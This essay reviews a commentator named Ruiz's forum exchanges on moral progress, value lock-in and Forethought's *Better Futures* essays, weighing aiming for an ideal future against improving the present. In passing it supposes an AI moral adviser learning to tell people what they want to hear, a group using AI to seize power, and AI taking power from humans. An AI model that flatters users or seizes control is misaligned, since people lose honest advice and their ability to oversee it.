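In the comments under *PhD on Moral Progress*, Ruiz welcomed the idea of AI values changing, which would be another way to avoid lock-in. He had in mind theories of cultural evolution, which treat ideas a bit like genes. People copy and vary them, and some spread more than others.

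Ideas can spread without being good, so an AI whose values evolved in this way might come to hold whatever values users or other AIs were most likely to copy. Ruiz sees the same problem in human politics, where he says a movement can use most of the mechanisms behind moral progress for an atrocity as easily as for a good cause. An AI with changing values would therefore also need a way to tell improvement from drift, and he doesn't offer one.

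### Safety before power

The order in which we make different kinds of progress may matter more than the overall speed, an idea Ruiz takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. If every future invention arrived ten years early, people would get better medicine sooner, but also engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. If one of these was going to wipe out humanity, it would do so ten years earlier. As Ruiz summarises Ord's argument, people who live earlier would be better off but humanity's total welfare wouldn't change.

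The argument depends on the threat to humanity coming from technology. If an asteroid were going to hit the Earth on a fixed date, getting rich sooner would be a clear gain. But when the danger comes from our own inventions, it makes sense to develop protective technologies, social norms and institutions first. Ruiz concludes that we should try to speed up moral and social progress relative to dangerous technology.

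Ruiz thinks technology and wealth have done more than moral argument to improve how people behave. If he is right, holding back technology in general might hold back moral progress too. He avoids part of this problem by targeting only potentially dangerous technology, and he admits that new technologies change people's moral and political beliefs in ways we can't yet predict.

He had applied the idea to AI in his comments of December 2023. He wanted to shift the balance of work towards safety for some years or decades, until researchers had figured out alignment, and then shift it back, without stopping work on making AI more capable. He looked to language models for help because he thought there were too few alignment researchers, or that people weren't smart enough to solve the problem alone. He also wanted somebody to estimate the trade-offs with a rough model, since he didn't know how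 close Chinese labs were to a breakthrough.

He made those remarks when people had GPT-4 in mind, and AI systems have since begun to do alignment research. But an alignment researcher can often measure whether a change has worked, for instance by counting how often a chatbot lies before and after it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI has got population ethics right.

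## Whether to aim for the best future or improve the present one

Someone who wants the best possible future needs answers about population ethics far more than someone who wants to improve the present. Ruiz compared these two aims in spring 2026, in comments on a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. He agrees with the essays that the best future is very hard to reach, and asks why, in that case, we should aim for it.

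### The island

Forethought's *Better Futures* is about what happens if humanity survives. In two of the essays, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a nearly ideal future, or eutopia, to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is big and close, if the navigation works and the crew steer towards the island, and if some of them can go ahead in smaller boats. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the island is small and far away.

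People sometimes hit small targets by aiming at them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if we survive, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. Some of the arguments in the essay raised his estimate to about 10 percent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent.

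How many futures count as nearly the best depends on your moral view. Many do on an easygoing view, and very few do on a fussy one. Suppose humanity ends poverty and disease and lives happily on Earth for a billion years. On an easygoing view, that may be about as good as things get. A total utilitarian will ask how many more happy lives there could have been around other stars, and may conclude that humanity has missed nearly all the value it could have achieved. Ruiz leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering, so he would also have to ask which kinds of mind can enjoy the most pleasure.

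A view can also be fussy because it multiplies several factors together. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as how well people treat digital minds and how well they use resources in space. A future that scores 60 percent on every factor achieves only about 8 percent of the possible value (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). A future that scores zero on any factor has no value, however well it does on the others.

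### Whether the crew will steer for it

Even if very few possible futures are close to the best one, society could still reach one of them if the people in charge knew what it was and wanted to get there. Forethought calls this WAM-convergence, short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It means most people with power come to understand accurately what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. They also have to care about doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be. If Alice helps the poor because she thinks that is best, but would keep doing the same thing after learning that something else was better, she doesn't have the right kind of motivation.

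If WAM-convergence were likely, even a global dictator might bring about a great future, because he would work out what was good and then do it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think WAM-convergence is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions. People today agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any aim. With much better technology, a hedonist might want everyone in a state of undifferentiated bliss. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what you want would object that people in that state barely want anything. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

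Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much, partly because we judge it by our own values. People who suffered discrimination also won many of the improvements by protesting and striking, which animals such as chickens can't do. Developers could design digital minds that never complain, even if their work is bad for them.

Very capable AI advisers would help by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people who start with different values and reflect on them in different ways could still reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake.

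Whether moral realism is true affects how likely convergence is. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the amount of convergence we would need is improbable if anti-realism is true. Even two hedonists could disagree about which experiences are best, and there would be no fact about which of them was right. If realism is true, people have something to converge on, but they might have no interest in acting on it.

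Forethought considers compromise the most likely route to a mostly great future, though only under the right conditions. If one group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds and another wants to keep Earth wild, both can get most of what they want. But bargaining also lets people threaten to create vast suffering unless others give in, and carrying out such a threat could destroy much of the future's value.

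### The ship

Tremlett (2026) announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* on 20 April that the EA Forum would feature the essays that week and that Moorhouse would answer questions. Ruiz posted his question in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He called the essays one of his favourite series but suggested a different metaphor, in which society is the ship itself, already drifting through a mostly uncharted sea with better and worse regions. The priority would then be to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions.

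Ruiz admits that a society that follows his advice will probably never reach eutopia. It would end up at a local optimum, better than anywhere nearby but not the best there is, though he adds that this could still be very good in absolute terms. He points out that the essays are also pessimistic about reaching eutopia, since they express doubt about WAM-convergence and describe serious obstacles to trade. If both approaches will probably miss, he prefers the one that makes things better along the way. He suggests aiming for regions that are very good, fairly easy to reach and resilient.

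This is still an ambitious programme. Ruiz says he defends "moral niche construction" in his own work, the view that we should reshape our institutions, our technologies and even our moral psychology. Biologists use "niche construction" for the way organisms change the environment that then shapes them, as beavers do when they build dams. The whistleblower protections that Ruiz counts as moral progress could be a moral version of this. As ways to change moral psychology, he mentions AI moral decision-makers and bioenhancement, which would mean altering people biologically so that they behave better.

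The AI part depends on whether developers can train a system to reason well about ethics. Moorhouse, answering someone else in the same thread, saw no strong reason why an AI couldn't do it in principle. But he noted that skills are much easier to train when there are plenty of uncontroversial right answers to learn from, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI might learn to tell people what they want to hear, and a society that relied on it to improve its morals would mostly hear its existing opinions repeated.

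Ruiz's approach is less demanding than aiming for the best possible future. We only have to compare options close to our present situation, much as the driver in Kitcher's analogy only has to see as far as the headlights reach. An anti-realist can make these comparisons using her own values.

But nearby comparisons can be controversial too. Forethought gives the example of family size. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian might see the move to smaller families as an enormous loss, while many people would call it progress. Ruiz doesn't say which direction he would choose.

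A society that is hard to disrupt is also hard to improve, so a resilient local optimum could become a mild form of value lock-in.

### What a small chance is worth

Ruiz asked whether the case for the island is a kind of fanaticism, in which a small chance of a huge benefit outweighs a reliable good. Neither he nor Moorhouse gives numbers, so those used here are invented for illustration.

Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, a worthless one is worth 0, and improving the present guarantees a future worth 40. Aiming for the best future gives 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 100p. The two options are equally good when p = 0.4. If the chance of reaching the best future is only 10 percent, aiming for it has an expected value of 10, and improving the present is worth four times as much.

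On a fussy view, the same good, stable society might be worth only 1 instead of 40, because the best future is so much better. Steering for the island then breaks even at a 1 percent chance of reaching it, and at a 10 percent chance it is worth ten times as much as improving the ship. On an easygoing view, the same society might be worth 90, and trying for the island would make sense only if the chance were above 90 percent.

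This is a problem for Ruiz, because he accepts that most plausible views are fussy. On such a view, besides showing that we will probably miss the best future, he would have to show that the chance of reaching it is extremely small, that aiming for it hardly improves that chance, or that a failed attempt would leave us much worse off.

The last of these could make a big difference. Suppose that failure is worth −20 instead of 0. Steering for the island then has an expected value of 100p − 20(1 − p), which equals a sure 40 at p = 0.5 and a sure 1 at p = 0.175. But on the fussy scale, −20 is an enormous catastrophe, perhaps with suffering across a large part of space, while an ordinary dictatorship on one planet would barely change the score.

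Moorhouse pointed out elsewhere in the thread that scores like these can also make a good future look worthless. A world that achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible could still be far better than ours, and its joy and freedom would be real. This supports Ruiz's claim that missing the island could still turn out very well, although it doesn't change the expected values.

### Moorhouse's reply

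Moorhouse agreed that the island metaphor can be confusing. It suggests that society either arrives or fails, but futures may not divide so neatly, and you can also ask how well things are going during the voyage. The value of the voyage might also depend on the route, just as a country's prosperity might be worth less if it was built on conquest. Moorhouse said he agreed with Ruiz if that was what Ruiz meant.

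Moorhouse took Ruiz to be worried about a "Hail Mary", a desperate long shot at the best future when we could be making a mediocre one slightly better. One danger is that the plan most likely to produce a great future has lower expected value than other plans. For example, people might centralise power on a massive scale and hope that whoever ends up with it makes the right decisions. Moorhouse found this worry fairly plausible, but doubted that anyone thinks we should maximise the chance of a great future no matter what we give up.

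He described the idea in *Better Futures* as a rule of thumb that it generally seems worthwhile to choose actions by whether they make great futures more likely. He compared it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" principle, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. Each rule is meant to approximate the choice with the highest expected value, so we should judge it by how well it does that.

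Moorhouse was also sympathetic to the worry that the long shot might have the highest expected value and still seem fanatical or wrong. He said you can accept that a plan has the highest expected value and deny that it is the right plan. The essays don't claim that such a plan is always the right one.

That answer is less useful to Ruiz than it would be to most people. Moorhouse noted that consequentialists, with some caveats, think the right action is the one with the highest expected value, and utilitarians are consequentialists. Ruiz could say that he only leans utilitarian and gives some weight to theories that are more cautious about risk. He wrote his master's thesis in London on that kind of problem, but he didn't bring it up here.

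Moorhouse ended by hoping that, in practice, aiming for truly great futures and improving on the default ones might call for "quite similar and compatible courses". His example was the concentration of power, which looks bad for both aims. A dictator can make life miserable now and stop anyone from looking for something better later.

### When the two aims conflict

In his reply to Moorhouse, Ruiz questioned the hope that the two courses are compatible. He recommended a passage in the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* about a problem Gaus calls "The Choice". Sometimes the local optimum lies in one direction and the global optimum, the best outcome of all, lies in another.

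Gaus thinks that in seeking justice we are often like a hiker in fog who wants to get as high as possible. If she always walks uphill, she will reach the top of the nearest hill, but the highest mountain may be behind her, and to reach it she would first have to go down into a valley. She can feel the slope under her feet but has only a rough idea of where the mountain is. Similarly, we know much more about societies like our own than about very different ones, so we have to choose between fairly certain improvements nearby and an ideal that we might have wrong.

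We could face this choice with digital minds. Suppose a company can build AI workers that enjoy serving people and never ask for anything. Using them would make almost everyone richer, and nobody would complain. But if the workers can have lives of their own, and a life of serving people is a poor one, the economy would come to depend on treating them badly. That would make it harder to reach a future in which they flourished.

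The two aims won't always conflict. A government could use the AI workers while paying for research into whether they are conscious, and pass a law that lets it change course. But these steps cost money and may slow things down, so people would still have to decide how much present benefit to give up.

Moorhouse's hope and Gaus's Choice are compatible, because two aims can agree on most decisions and conflict on a few. Ruiz's point matters most if those few include the hardest to reverse.

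### Surviving and still losing most of the value

Ruiz used the distinction between easygoing and fussy views again on 19 May 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, had asked why people who care about the far future now worry so much about dangers other than extinction, such as a small group using AI to seize power. The change puzzled her because the effects of most actions fade over the centuries, while extinction seems permanent.

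In a comment that got 3 points, Ruiz suggested that one reason to aim for the best future might be that the true moral view is fussy, in which case humanity could survive and still miss most of the achievable value. If the true view is easygoing, most of that value arrives by default once humanity survives, so extinction is the main thing to prevent. He listed early decisions that might have permanent effects: how we treat digital minds, what we conclude about population ethics, how we divide up resources in space, and which value systems AI amplifies. He added that this didn't settle what to prioritise, and that he might be biased because he had just reread *Better Futures*.

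His phrase "the true moral view" sounds like moral realism, but it comes after an "if" in a quick comment. An anti-realist could make the same argument by asking whether her own values are fussy.

MacAskill made a related point under the same post. He thought there was less than a 1 percent chance that something before 2100 would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. Even if AI took power from humans, he expected the AI to spread there itself. He thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that something in that period would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, though he thought the chance was lower for effects we could predict.

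Hutchinson agreed with Ruiz that the gap in value between ordinary survival and utopia matters. But she said the argument had been around since at least the late 2010s, so it didn't explain why people had changed their minds recently. Perhaps more people had read it by now, in which case those who already knew it had less reason to change their priorities. She also questioned how permanent some early decisions would be. When another commenter suggested that the first missions to other galaxies would lock in their senders' values, she replied that later, faster probes might overtake the first ones.

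Ruiz's two comments are in slight tension. In the discussion thread he was willing to give up on reaching the best future, but under Hutchinson's post he treated missing most of the achievable value as a serious loss. He can consistently say both, because a loss can be enormous even when trying to prevent it isn't the best plan. Some of the decisions on his list matter on either approach. For example, creating billions of digital minds that suffer would be terrible whether or not anyone was aiming for the best future.
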